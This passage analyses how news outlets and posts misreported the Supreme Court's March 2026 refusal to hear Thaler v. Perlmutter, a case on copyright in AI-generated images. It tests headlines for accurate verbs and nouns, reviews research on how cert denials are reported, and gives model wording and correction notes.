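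In the third case, a Los Angeles company prints a designer's AI-assisted picture on T-shirts without permission. The Office has refused to register the picture because she would not disclaim the AI-generated parts, so she notifies the Register and sues the company for infringement. The company may first argue that her application was not in proper form. If that fails, it can argue that the picture has no human author and cite *Thaler* as persuasive authority, but it cannot cite the Supreme Court's denial as a ruling in its favor.

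The California judge must follow *Urantia*, in which the court required some human creativity but found it in the questions people asked and the way they arranged the material. *Naruto* does not help the company, because the designer is a person. Unlike Thaler and Allen, she is not limited to the papers that the Copyright Office saw, because hers is an infringement suit. She can show the jury her prompts, sketches and rejected versions, and explain what she changed and why. The company can use the same evidence to argue that the software made the choices that matter.

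## Checking the March 2026 headlines against the record

Reports of the *Thaler* denial ranged from accurate to partly invented. Reuters described it correctly on March 2, and a day later an art magazine quoted reasoning that the Supreme Court never gave. Readers can catch most of the mistakes by checking whether a headline's verb matches what the Court did and whether its noun matches the kind of work in the case. The items below show what people published and are not legal authority.

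### Testing the verb

SCOTUSblog's copy of the docket lists "Petition DENIED" for March 2, so a headline's verb is accurate if it means that the Court did not take the case. "Declines to hear" is the plainest choice, used in Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026) and, two days later, in PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case*. CNET's *Supreme Court Declines Case on Granting Copyright to AI-Created Art* shortens it to "declines". "Turns away", "won't hear" and "lets stand" are also accurate. Even PhotoWorkout's *Supreme Court Kills AI Copyright Case* is defensible, because the denial ended Thaler's lawsuit.

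Headlines that use "rules", "affirms", "upholds" or "confirms" are inaccurate because they imply that the justices decided whether Thaler was right. ArtDependence's *U.S. Supreme Court rules AI cannot hold Copyrights* (2026) and No Film School's *The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art* (2026), both dated March 3, make this mistake. De Boer's *Why AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted, According to the Supreme Court*, written for the technology site Gadget Review, has no such verb but is also inaccurate, because it attributes to the Court a statement of law that the Court did not make.

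The Court did rule on a different copyright case in the first half of 2026. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) includes a major Supreme Court opinion that limited when internet service providers are liable for contributing to copyright infringement.

The Court denied Thaler's petition, so the accuracy of a headline with "denies" or "rejects" depends on the verb's object. The title of Nelson's post for a student journal at Syracuse University, *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, is acceptable because the petition was roughly an appeal. IPWatchdog's headline, in which the Court denies his "latest attempt to register" the copyright, is a little looser because the justices had no application in front of them, but readers learn only that he failed again. Bomboy's headline, in which the Court denies an "authorship claim", is borderline because a court that denies a claim has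 usually considered it.

W&V's *Warum KI niemals träumt* (2026), a column in a German marketing magazine, more clearly misreports the refusal as a ruling. The line above its headline includes the word *Urteil* (a court's judgment), and according to the introduction, the Court refused copyright to machine-made pictures. A more accurate German word is *Nichtannahme* ("non-acceptance"), which lawyers use when Germany's constitutional court declines to take up a complaint.

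Some articles correctly reported in their titles that the Court had declined the case, but then wrongly treated the denial as support for the human authorship rule. The headline of Paige (2026), *Supreme Court Won't Hear AI Copyright Case*, continues with "Confirming That Fully AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted". AI Copyright Legal's *Supreme Court Denies AI Copyright Challenge* adds "Human Authorship Now Settled Law" to its title. Lawyers make this mistake too. Mondaq's legal alert, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*, has an accurate title but says that the denial "does reinforce a foundational principle". Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) is more careful, saying that the Court left the D.C. Circuit's opinion standing "and unaddressed by the Supreme Court".

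De Boer, No Film School and the newsletter New York Cartoons all wrote that the Court had cemented the human-authorship rule. This is true only for Thaler, because the denial did not change the legal position of other litigants.

In the body of her post, Nelson writes that the Court's silence "effectively affirms" the Copyright Office's position. With "effectively," she concedes that the Court did not formally affirm anything, but a denial also differs from an affirmance in its effect, because it binds no other court.

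### Testing the noun

The case was about a fully AI-generated work. A headline that states a rule about "AI art" or "AI images" also covers AI-assisted work, which the D.C. Circuit did not rule on.

The test matters only when the headline states a rule. Reuters' phrase "AI-generated material" is broad, but it only identifies the subject of a dispute that the Court declined to hear, so it doesn't mislead readers about which works have copyright. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) is more exact, because "AI alone" describes what Thaler had told the Copyright Office.

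ArtDependence makes a different mistake by confusing authorship with ownership. Its headline is about whether AI can hold copyrights, and its story says Thaler tried to register the AI as the copyright holder. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner. AI Copyright Legal also says AI cannot "hold" copyrights, and the key points above de Boer's article say AI systems cannot "own" them. The mistake matters because a person who used AI to make a picture wants to know whether *she* can own the copyright, and a rule that software cannot own property would not tell her.

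Tangermann's Futurism story, *The Supreme Court Just Dealt a Crushing Blow to "AI Artists"*, correctly reports that the Court declined to hear the case, but its title implies that artists lost a case. Thaler had not claimed to be the artist. The phrase "AI artists" suggests users of image generators such as Midjourney, who say they are the authors. Tangermann relied on Reuters, which had separated those users' claims from Thaler's.

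### The ToonHive post

The item here with the largest known audience is a post from the account ToonHive. It had 10.5 million views and more than 215,000 likes when Andres Guadamuz, who writes about technology law, described it in *A recent entry into paradise* on his blog, TechnoLlama. The ToonHive post's first sentence states that AI-generated artwork is "officially" ineligible for copyright because the Supreme Court "declined to review" an appeal. Its second begins "The court rules that artwork needs to have a human creator".

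Whoever wrote the post therefore knew that the Court had declined the case. The post names only the Supreme Court, though a generous reader could take "the court" in the second sentence to mean the D.C. Circuit, which did hold something close to this. The word "officially" makes the post more misleading because it suggests that the law changed on March 2.

Guadamuz called the post perhaps the worst example of the misinformation he had seen, but said it had "a small kernel of truth". He explained that the denial set no precedent and that the D.C. Circuit's decision was narrow, because Thaler had sought a kind of machine authorship that does not match how most people use generative AI.

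His correction is right about what the Supreme Court did, but one sentence overstates the D.C. Circuit's ruling. He wrote that *Thaler* "definitively establishes" that work created solely by AI cannot receive copyright in the United States, and that the point is settled at the circuit court level. Only the D.C. Circuit, one of thirteen federal courts of appeals, has decided a case about a fully AI-generated work.

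### Repeats in June and October

The looser wording was still appearing months later. On June 19, the Nebraska newspaper the Star-Herald posted Webber (2026), *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*, an article for marketers that the site labels as provided content. The Omaha World-Herald, the Montana Standard and the Ravalli Republic posted it on their websites the same day. The headline says "Just", but the Court had refused the case three and a half months earlier. The summary that the sites supply to search engines is much more accurate than the headline. It says the Court declined to hear the case, and it limits the rule to "purely AI-generated images".

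By contrast, the headline of an October article on the site Auton AI News, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026), passes the verb test, and the story gives the correct date of March 2. But its summary for search engines says the Copyright Office and the Supreme Court "affirm" that only human-created content can have copyright, which may mislead people who see the article only in search results. Mills had already described the denial correctly on September 9, in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*.

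Six days after the October article, the same site ran a weekly roundup, Auton AI News' *AI Copyright Ruling Bars AI Systems From Holding Claims* (2026). Its search summary begins "Supreme Court upholds AI copyright ban". The text correctly says the Court "declined to hear" the case, but presents the denial as news from the week of October 20–26, more than seven months after it happened. Someone trying to verify this by looking for a recent Supreme Court order on copyright would find the October 19 orders about Blackbeard's ship and the songwriter Cyril Vetter, neither of which involved AI.

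### Results

The table also includes PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*, whose headline and story fail in different ways. All dates are in 2026.

| Item | Date | Exact wording | Verb | Noun | Does the story correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | March 2 | "US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material" | Pass | Pass | No need |
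| IPWatchdog | March 2 | "Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image" | Pass | Pass | No need |
| PetaPixel | March 4 | "Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case" | Pass | Pass | No need |
| Nelson | Undated | "SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal" | Pass | Pass | The story is worse: "effectively affirms" |
| PC Gamer | March | "AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted", then "as US Supreme Court declines to hear case" | Pass | Fail | It fixes the noun ("purely") but spoils the verb ("has affirmed") |
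| Paige | March 3 | "Supreme Court Won't Hear AI Copyright Case", then "Confirming That Fully AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted" | Mixed | Pass | Partly; it repeats that the Court declined |
| ArtDependence | March 3 | "U.S. Supreme Court rules AI cannot hold Copyrights" | Fail | Fail | The story is worse: it quotes the Court |
| No Film School | March 3 | "The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art" | Fail | Fail | Partly: "declined to hear", then "the law of the land" |
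| ToonHive, quoted in TechnoLlama | By March 6 | "The court rules that artwork needs to have a human creator" | Fail | Fail, in the sentence before | Partly; the post also has "declined to review" |
| W&V | March 9 | "US Supreme Court Urteil" | Fail | None given | The story is worse: it describes the Court's reasoning |
| De Boer | Undated | "Why AI-Generated Art Can't Be Copyrighted, According to the Supreme Court" | Fail | Fail | Partly; it mentions the refusal and AI-assisted work |
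| Webber | June 19 | "The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned" | Fail | Fail | The search summary corrects both |
| Mills | October 20 | "Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright Claims" | Pass | Unclear | Yes, but the search summary has "affirm" |
| Auton AI News | October 26 | "Supreme Court upholds AI copyright ban" (search summary) | Fail | Fail | It fixes the verb but gets the date wrong |

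Mills's noun is unclear because "AI copyright claims" could mean claims by machines or claims by people who use them.

### Stories that differ from their headlines

Reading the full story doesn't always help a reader who distrusts the headline. PC Gamer's headline uses the right verb and includes the word "still", which correctly implies that nothing changed. But the story's first sentence attributes to Reuters a claim it didn't make, that the Court "has affirmed" the Copyright Office's stance.

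No Film School's writer told readers that everything he was saying came from The Verge, a technology news site. In The Verge's headline, which Nelson's footnotes record, the Court "declines to review the rule". No Film School's writer kept the correct verb in the body of his article, but put "Just Ruled" in the headline and later called the denial a "landmark ruling". Judging by the two headlines, he seems to have introduced the error himself rather than copied it from The Verge.

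According to ArtDependence, the Court emphasized that "human authorship is a foundational requirement of copyright law" and clarified that "author" refers to humans and not machines. The order contains neither statement. The first looks like trial judge Howell's "bedrock requirement of copyright", perhaps after translation into another language and back, since the story dates the denial to "the 2nd, local time", a phrase typical of reports for readers abroad. The second closely resembles a sentence that Reuters quoted from the Trump administration, Thaler's opponent in the case.

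W&V's columnist described the justices' legal reasoning as extremely brief and unmistakable, and paraphrased it as saying that there is no copyright where there is no human creator. The justices gave no reasoning. He then called their refusal a judgment and drew philosophical conclusions about human creativity from it.

The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* is a correction that is still ambiguous about which court ruled. It correctly reports that the Court refused the case and that the status of AI-assisted work remains open, and its headline can fairly call the refusal a "decision." But the sentence after the one reporting the refusal describes what "the ruling" covers, and readers cannot easily tell that the only rulings came from the lower courts.

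Some articles with accurate headlines also got details wrong. Reuters called Thaler's machine DABUS, the system from his patent cases, but his copyright application named the Creativity Machine. ArtDependence, No Film School, de Boer and The Decoder made the same mistake. PetaPixel cited Reuters but used the right name. Nelson's footnote for the D.C. Circuit's decision gives the wrong volume and page, and dates the decision to 2023 instead of 2025.

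### Did most of the media get it wrong?

Guadamuz wrote that the one-line docket entry "makes most of the reporting inaccurate". Others have limited this criticism to the American media. It may be true, but the items here cannot show it.

Four of the 14 items in the table (29%) pass both tests. This percentage is worthless as an estimate for the coverage as a whole, because many of the items were included for their instructive mistakes. Adding the accurate headlines from CNET, Morgan Lewis and Vadum, along with two that Nelson cites from Courthouse News and National Today, would raise the share to nine of 19 (47%) without any change in the coverage itself.

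The items are not independent. Webber's article appeared on at least four newspaper sites, so a count could treat it as one mistake or four. Accurate reports raise the same problem. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the Reuters story in full, and other subscribing papers could do the same. The repeated DABUS error also suggests that several writers worked from one wire story or from one another.

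"Most" could refer to articles or to views. Most articles could be right even if most views went to wrong ones, because a single post, with 10.5 million views, can be seen more often than a great many legal alerts combined. Guadamuz was describing what people had probably seen online, so his impression may be better evidence of what circulated than of what newsrooms published. A view count also doesn't show how many people read the post or believed it.

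To measure the error rate, a researcher would first define the coverage to be checked, for example every English-language headline about the case in a news database from March 2 to March 9. Two people would then independently grade a random sample, scoring headlines and stories separately. With 100 headlines, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. Until someone does this, we can say only that many reports, including some with large audiences, got the refusal wrong and that many others got it right.

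### Reading the denial as a win for AI art

Someone who learns that the Supreme Court did not rule against AI art may conclude that AI art can be copyrighted. None of the items in the table contains this mistake, but true facts can easily lead to it. Phyllis Schlafly Eagles asked the justices to confirm that AI-created works are ineligible for copyright, and the justices declined. A headline such as "Supreme Court refuses to bar copyright for AI art" would be literally accurate but misleading, because the Court also refused to allow it, and the judgment against Thaler stands.

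PC Gamer also mentions that in 2025 the creator of an image generator called Invoke registered copyright in an AI-generated image, a fact that could reinforce the error. The Copyright Office registered the image because it contained enough human authorship, and did so before the justices considered Thaler's petition. The registration is evidence of how the Office treats AI-assisted work, but the Supreme Court's denial did not cause it or make it more secure.

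This error could cost a company money if it published a poster generated from a one-line prompt, expecting to sue anyone who copied it. The Copyright Office would refuse to register the image if the company honestly described how it was made, and the copier could cite the D.C. Circuit's opinion in court.

### The defense that the practical result is the same

The best defense of the loose wording is that most readers want to know whether they can get copyright in a picture that software made, not which institution made the rule. The answer is no everywhere in the country, because the Copyright Office is a federal agency and applies the same policy to an applicant in Denver as to one in Washington. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the US Copyright Office's 2025 report as saying that content "entirely generated by AI" cannot have copyright protection.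 A year later, in the Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers called the unedited Midjourney picture in Jason Allen's case "machine-made" and "not copyrightable".

This defense works for a person who typed a short prompt and accepted the first picture. Even Guadamuz, who objected strongly to the headlines, doubts that his own AI-generated pictures of llamas would qualify for copyright protection.

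But the defense covers only what the headline says about copyright. The practical answer was the same on March 1, and it came from the Copyright Office and the lower courts. Words such as "just", "now" and "official" mislead readers about where the answer came from and when. Writers don't need the loose wording to save space, either. PetaPixel's accurate headline has 54 characters, and ArtDependence's inaccurate one has 50.

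The defense fails altogether for AI-assisted work, because the Office registers some of these pictures and refuses others. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes how Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had AI image-editing software render the photograph in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused several times to register the result, saying the software had generated the expressive elements. A lawsuit over the refusal, *Suryast U.S. Enterprises v. Perlmutter*, reached a federal court in California on May 8, 2026, two months after the denial in *Thaler*.

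Sahni supplied an original photograph, so his case differs from Thaler's, and even from Allen's, in which the picture began with text prompts. A headline saying that the Supreme Court ruled out copyright for "AI art" would suggest that Sahni's suit was hopeless from the start. No Supreme Court decision on AI requires the judge to side with the Copyright Office, though the judge may well do so.

The Office's policy is also a less reliable substitute for a Supreme Court ruling than the defense implies. Courts can disagree with it, and the Office can refuse only what it recognizes as AI-generated. PC Gamer writes that the process runs "more or less on the honor system", and notes that the Office registered a comic book before learning that its images came from AI.

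Readers who plan to *use* other people's AI pictures run a different risk. New York Cartoons told its subscribers that AI art "belongs to the public", and the browser-tab title of Webber's article calls the public domain "the safe bet". Judge Howell's reasoning supports them only for fully AI-generated pictures, and only on copyright in the picture itself. A marketer usually cannot tell by looking at a picture whether a person edited or arranged it and so may hold copyright in the edits or arrangement. The picture may also reproduce someone else's work. Tangermann points out that OpenAI's tools can easily generate copyrighted characters, and that Warner Bros. Discovery has sued Midjourney. A marketer who puts such a character in an advertisement could infringe the studio's copyright even if nobody owns copyright in the picture itself.

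## Why the error recurs and how to write or correct the report

Newsrooms were reporting the Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases as rulings long before anyone claimed copyright in a machine-made image. The mistake often appears after the reporter has finished writing, and avoiding it takes no extra space.

### Denials on the evening news

In *Supreme Court Decided Today or Did It?*, political scientists Slotnick and Segal (1994) examined all 41 stories that the television networks' evening newscasts ran about the Court's decisions on whether to hear cases (grants and denials of certiorari) in its 1989–90 term. They coded each story for technical features, such as its length and place in the broadcast, and for what the Court had done, how the network presented it, and how definitive the Court's action was.

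The networks did a credible job with grants, but their reporting of denials was "much more problematic". Slotnick and Segal found this puzzling because some newscasts had described docketing decisions accurately.

A grant of review is probably easier to report accurately because a ruling is expected later, and few people would confuse the two. A denial ends the case, as a ruling often does, so it looks the same as a ruling to someone who follows only who won and who lost.

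The textbook chapter *The Courts in the Information Age* repeats an example from Slotnick and Segal's 1998 book. In April 1990, an NBC anchor announced that the Court had "upheld a ban on dances" in the public school of Purdy, Missouri, when the justices had only refused to review the case. The book's chapter on docketing decisions, online as *The Supreme Court Decided Today …* (2009), opens with a complaint from Toni House, the Court's public information officer. She said she wanted to smack the CBS anchor Dan Rather every time he reported that the Court had "upheld" something, because he had been around long enough to know better.

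Larger recent studies leave denials out. Matthias (2023), in *High Court in Low Definition*, compared almost three decades of coverage on ABC, Fox News and MSNBC, but included only cases the Court had heard and decided. Zilis, Wedeking and Denison (2017), in *Hitting the "Bullseye" in Supreme Court Coverage*, collected 1,075 online reports from 29 outlets, all about rulings. Neither study can show whether the reporting of denials has improved since 1990. Later complaints from law professors show that the mistake persists, but not how common it is.

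### Fantasy baseball, Elvis and abortion

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Agrees*, the law professor Eugene Volokh objected to a *Los Angeles Times* headline, "Fantasy baseball leagues can use real players' names, Supreme Court agrees". The justices had denied a petition without agreeing with either side. The subheading correctly reported that they had turned the players down, and the reporter, David Savage, explained in his last paragraph that the denial set no precedent.

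In 2009, Fox News ran the headline "Supreme Court Strikes Down Case From Man Claiming to Be Elvis Presley's Son". Courts strike down laws, and this case did not involve one. The story itself made clear that the Court had only refused review, but Dorf, in *When Is a Cert Denial News?*, called it a frontrunner for the most misleading report of a denial that term. He suspected that Fox ran it in the politics section to suggest that frivolous lawsuits were clogging the courts, though he also mentioned a simpler explanation, that editors like odd stories about celebrities.

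The third complaint concerns a dismissal, which is different from a refusal to hear a case but has a similar legal effect. In June 2024, the Court accidentally posted a draft order dismissing a case about Idaho's abortion law that it had already agreed to hear. Bloomberg reported the draft, and CNN summarized its report under the headline "Supreme Court Appears to Side with Biden Admin in Abortion Case". In *To All Journalists and Editors Who Write About the Supreme Court*, a column for the legal commentary site Verdict, Amar (2024) pointed out that the administration had asked the justices to affirm a lower court's order against Idaho, and they had not done so.

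CNN's mistake was partly understandable, because when the Court dismissed the case, it also lifted its hold on the lower court's order, which helped the administration. But a party can benefit from an order without the justices agreeing with its arguments.

Amar found the same confusion in CNN's coverage of *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided that week. The justices held that those challenging the government's contacts with social media companies lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. CNN reported that the Court had allowed the government to keep pressing the companies to remove posts. In both stories, CNN reported an answer to a legal question that the Court had not decided.

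### How the wrong verb gets in

The stories under the *Los Angeles Times* and Fox News headlines both described the denial correctly. Volokh stressed that reporters generally do not write their own headlines. In the WNYC Studios handbook, the NPR correspondent Nina Totenberg says she works hard to make a sentence both right and understandable, but when she falls slightly short, an anchor, editor or headline writer decides, "Oh I can fix that." Adam Liptak of the *New York Times* blames editors who do not follow the Court and exaggerate the importance of an item they see on the wires.

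When one outlet rewrites another's story, the person choosing the words is even further removed from the court's order. CNN worked from Bloomberg's report, and in March 2026 No Film School's writer changed The Verge's "declines to review" to "Just Ruled".

#### Too few specialists

Reporters who cover the Court full time know what a denial is, but there are few of them. Greenhouse, who had covered the Court for the *New York Times* since 1978, wrote in *Telling the Court's story* in the 1990s that about three dozen correspondents were accredited. Usually no more than six were at their desks on a day without a session. The Scripps-Howard newspaper chain had just moved its experienced Court reporter to another beat and left the job unfilled. Greenhouse's *Journalists and the Supreme Court* (2000) reports that about two dozen reporters held permanent credentials at the Court, compared with some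 5,000 at Congress.

These numbers are old, but Zilis and colleagues still described many outlets as reluctant to keep a specialist at the Court and many reporters as untrained in law. They also warned that coverage much simpler than the opinion it describes tends to contain errors. A denial carries a different risk because the order is a single sentence, which leaves nothing to simplify. A writer who expects the Court to have explained its decision may supply an explanation from elsewhere.

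#### Unusual cases and missing explanations

The justices do not hold news conferences, and reporters cannot call them to ask what an opinion means. House described her office as one that "doesn't interpret". According to Greenhouse, reporters who are unsure how to assess a decision often quote the parties and outside experts. When the Court denies a petition, the parties' statements may be the only reasoning available, and someone carelessly rewriting a story can attribute them to the Court. ArtDependence seems to have done this with the government's argument about the word "author".

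Politicians call reporters about stories they dislike, but Greenhouse found that justices seldom respond "even to rank error". The winning side also has little reason to object to a headline that exaggerates its victory, so an editor may publish the same mistake for years without hearing about it.

The denials that make the news are also unusual. The WNYC Studios handbook, from the mid-2010s, estimates that the Court issues about 70 major decisions a year and declines to hear more than 7,000 cases. Almost all the refusals go unreported. Greenhouse explains that a refusal may be newsworthy because it ends a case the public has followed for years. Strange facts help too. Dahlia Lithwick of Slate says Court reporters get "very very excited" by them, even when the facts have no bearing on the legal issue.

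Matthias classes copyright with economic cases, which television news hardly mentions even when the Court decides them. But Thaler's case involved a machine that makes pictures, which interested writers at art, film and gaming sites, who have little practice reading the Court's order lists.

#### Short verbs

Space explains little, because the accurate "won't hear" is only three characters longer than "upholds".

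"Rules" is also attractive because a legal conclusion can follow it. A headline writer can put "AI art can't be copyrighted" after "Supreme Court rules", but not after "Supreme Court won't hear". An editor who wants the conclusion in the headline therefore needs a verb like "rules", and can use it accurately by making the subject the appeals court that reached the conclusion.

Many newsrooms also like to present cases as contests. Matthias reviews research on how television stories about the Court use winners, losers and phrases such as "strike down" and "big victory". Thaler did lose, so the headline "Thaler loses bid for Supreme Court hearing over AI image" would keep that framing without reporting a ruling the Court didn't make.

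### What readers remember

Amar writes, without giving figures, that many people read only headlines and opening sentences. A misleading headline can also affect people who read the whole story.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested the effects of misleading headlines in two experiments, reported in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*. In the first, participants read factual news articles and opinion pieces. The misleading headlines emphasized a secondary point instead of the main one. The researchers then tested participants' memory of the articles and used less direct questions to see how they reasoned about them. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* quotes their conclusion that such headlines "affect readers' memory for news articles".

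The headline influenced what participants remembered even though they had the accurate information in front of them. This weakens a common defense of bad headlines, that the story corrects any wrong impression.

The experiment does not show how strong the effect would be for a court story. Its headlines were misleading in emphasis, whereas "Supreme Court rules" is false when the Court has only denied a petition. A false headline might mislead readers more, or less if they notice that the story contradicts it. Either way, an editor should correct the headline even if the article is right.

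### Four facts to establish before writing

A report of a denial needs four facts. For *Thaler*, they are as follows.

| Fact | Answer | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the Supreme Court do? | It declined to hear the case and gave no reasons | Docket 25-449, entry for March 2, 2026 |
| Whose ruling stands? | The D.C. Circuit's, from March 18, 2025 | The lower court named on the docket |
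| What did that court hold? | The Copyright Act requires a human author | The court's opinion, 130 F.4th 1039 |
| Where does the holding bind? | In later D.C. Circuit panels and the federal trial court in Washington | The list of federal circuits |

Reports most often leave out the fourth fact. Amy Howe of SCOTUSblog stressed it to WNYC Studios, and Volokh made the same point about fantasy baseball, where another court could still rule for different players in a later lawsuit.

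The same four questions apply to petitions from state courts, although the answer to the last one changes. In October 2002, the justices declined to hear a libel appeal from Richard Jewell, a security guard whom an Atlanta newspaper had reported as a suspect in the 1996 Olympic bombing. He was appealing a ruling by the Georgia Court of Appeals, which could bind lower courts in Georgia but not courts in Alabama.

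Reporters can do most of this work before the order comes out. Greenhouse says specialists study the petitions listed for each conference and pick out the newsworthy ones in advance. The *Thaler* docket showed on February 11 that the justices would consider the petition on February 27. Newsrooms had almost three weeks before the March 2 order to look up the D.C. Circuit's holding and draft one story for a grant and another for a denial.

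### The Thaler story at three lengths

A headline has room for the first fact and a precise description of the work:

> Supreme Court declines to hear copyright case over image credited only to AI

"Credited only to AI" describes what Thaler wrote on his application. It is safer than "made only by AI", because no court heard evidence about how he had made the picture. Where space is tight, this version has only 46 characters:

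> Supreme Court won't hear case on AI-only image

A two-sentence post can include all four facts:

> The Supreme Court declined to hear a copyright case over an image credited only to AI and made no ruling on AI art. The D.C. Circuit's 2025 ruling that the Copyright Act requires a human author stands, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

The words "made no ruling on AI art" follow "declined to hear" because many readers do not know that a refusal leaves the legal question open. The second sentence prevents the opposite mistake of thinking that Thaler won or that there is no law on AI art.

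The post has 247 characters, so it fits within a 280-character limit. It is also short enough for television. Matthias reports Slotnick and Segal's finding that 125 of the 245 network stories about the Court in the 1989 term ran for 30 seconds or less. At 135 words a minute, the speaking rate Matthias uses, an anchor would read the post's 45 words in 20 seconds.

A brief of exactly 100 words leaves room to mention AI-assisted work:

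> The Supreme Court declined on March 2 to hear Stephen Thaler's appeal over copyright in an image he said an AI system had made alone. The justices gave no reasons and did not rule on AI art. Their refusal leaves in place a 2025 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., must follow it, but judges elsewhere do not have to. The appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute to AI-assisted work. The Copyright Office assesses such work case by case.

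An editor who needs to shorten the brief should cut the last sentence first. Cutting the fourth would leave readers to assume that the D.C. Circuit's rule binds the whole country.

### "Let stand" or "declined to hear"

Many careful writers say that the Court "let stand" a lower court's ruling, and Liptak uses the phrase in the WNYC Studios handbook. Dorf considers it correct but risky, because people without legal training may think the justices examined the ruling and decided on the merits to let it stand. He offers no evidence about how readers understand the phrase, but the concern is reasonable, because in ordinary English someone who lets a thing happen has usually thought about it and found it acceptable.

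"Declined to hear" avoids this problem because a court can't approve an argument it refused to hear. The justices do read petitions, so "hear" is not literally exact, but it does not suggest a ruling. However, someone who reads only that the Court declined to hear a case about AI art does not learn that Thaler lost, or that a lower court's decision is still in force.

*Supreme Court declines to hear several media law appeals* (2002), a Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press article that covered Jewell's case, solves this by using both expressions. The headline reports the refusal, and the line below it adds that "lower court decisions will stand" in cases about libel, access and broadcasting.

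Changing the subject of the sentence from the Court to the ruling largely answers Dorf's objection. "The ruling stands" is closer to what happened than "the Court let the ruling stand", which has the justices doing something to the ruling. The best wording is therefore "declined to hear" for the Supreme Court and "stands" or "remains in place" for the lower court's decision, with that court named. If there is room for only one, "declined to hear" is safer.

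The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press has written that the Court "denied review". This phrase is short, accurate, and clearer than "denied the appeal" about what the Court refused. "Denied certiorari" is exact but should be used only in publications for lawyers.

### How Mayer Brown updated its note

The law firm Mayer Brown corrected a factual mistake in its account of *Thaler*. The first version, which JD Supra posted as *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026), described Thaler as a computer scientist who "provided prompts to his AI system" and did not edit the result. The version on Mondaq (2026) says Thaler told the firm's lawyers that he had neither prompted the system nor altered the image afterwards.

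The first wording could have misled readers about the law. If Thaler had typed prompts, the D.C. Circuit's decision would look like a ruling against people who use image generators in the ordinary way. Artists might then have concluded that the court had rejected prompting as a form of authorship, a question it never considered.

The firm handled the correction well. It marked the update in the title, so returning readers could see the change, and it attributed the new information to Thaler instead of stating it as fact. Attribution was wise because Thaler had told the district court that he "provided instructions and directed his AI", which is hard to reconcile with his statement that he did not prompt it. A writer can report both statements without deciding which is right.

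The firm could have said more clearly what it had changed. The revised paragraph on Mondaq does not mention the earlier claim about prompts, so someone who had already repeated that claim would have to compare the two versions to find the mistake. The copy on JD Supra kept the original wording, with no sign that a later version existed.

Two other errors remained after the update. Both versions report that the Ninth Circuit "affirmed the need for human authorship" in *Naruto v. Slater*, the monkey selfie case, but the court decided only that the monkey could not sue. Both also cite page 2017 for the Federal Circuit's decision in *Thaler v. Vidal*, which begins on page 1207. When one mistake turns up in a legal story, the rest is worth checking against the original documents.

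### Correcting a false headline

If a site has published "Supreme Court rules AI art can't be copyrighted", the editor should change the headline first, because people who never open the story still see it in search results and shared links. Many publishing systems store the browser-tab title, search summary and social media preview separately, so the editor needs to check each one. The search summary of Mills's October article, for example, contained a stray "affirm".

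The story then needs a note that readers can see. This one identifies the error, replaces it and tells them what remains in force:

> Correction, March 4: We wrongly reported in our headline that the Supreme Court had ruled that AI art cannot be copyrighted. The Court declined to hear the case and did not rule on that question. A federal appeals court's 2025 decision against Stephen Thaler remains in place.

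Editors sometimes avoid repeating a false claim in a correction because they fear that people will remember the claim and forget that it was wrong. *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, by Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim, notes that this view once prevailed. More recent research has found that reminding people of the false version improves both their memory and the accuracy of their beliefs, and the paper's two experiments with news headlines showed the same benefits. The experiments did not test corrections of legal news, but their results support naming the error rather than using a vague note such as "This story has been updated".

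The last sentence of the model note should keep readers from taking the correction as a win for AI art.

A story that attributes reasoning to the justices needs more than a changed verb. If the writer quotes the Court as calling human authorship a "foundational requirement", the editor has to find out who used those words or remove the quotation. The editor should then tell readers in the correction that the Court gave no reasons.

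A reader who spots the mistake can make the editor's job easier by supplying the evidence and the replacement wording:

> The Supreme Court denied review in Thaler v. Perlmutter (No. 25-449) on March 2, 2026, and issued no opinion. Could you change "rules" to "declines to hear" in your headline?

The docket number lets the editor check the claim in about a minute without relying on a stranger's account of the law. A request for one specific change is also more likely to succeed than a long explanation of certiorari.

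Copies are harder to correct. A publisher can ask its syndication partners to replace the text, but each site would have to change its own page, and four newspaper sites had Webber's June article. On social media, the person who posted the error should delete it or reply to it with the correction, since a separate post will not reach everyone who saw the first. People who shared a screenshot will still have the false version, and the most useful thing to send them is probably the docket entry.
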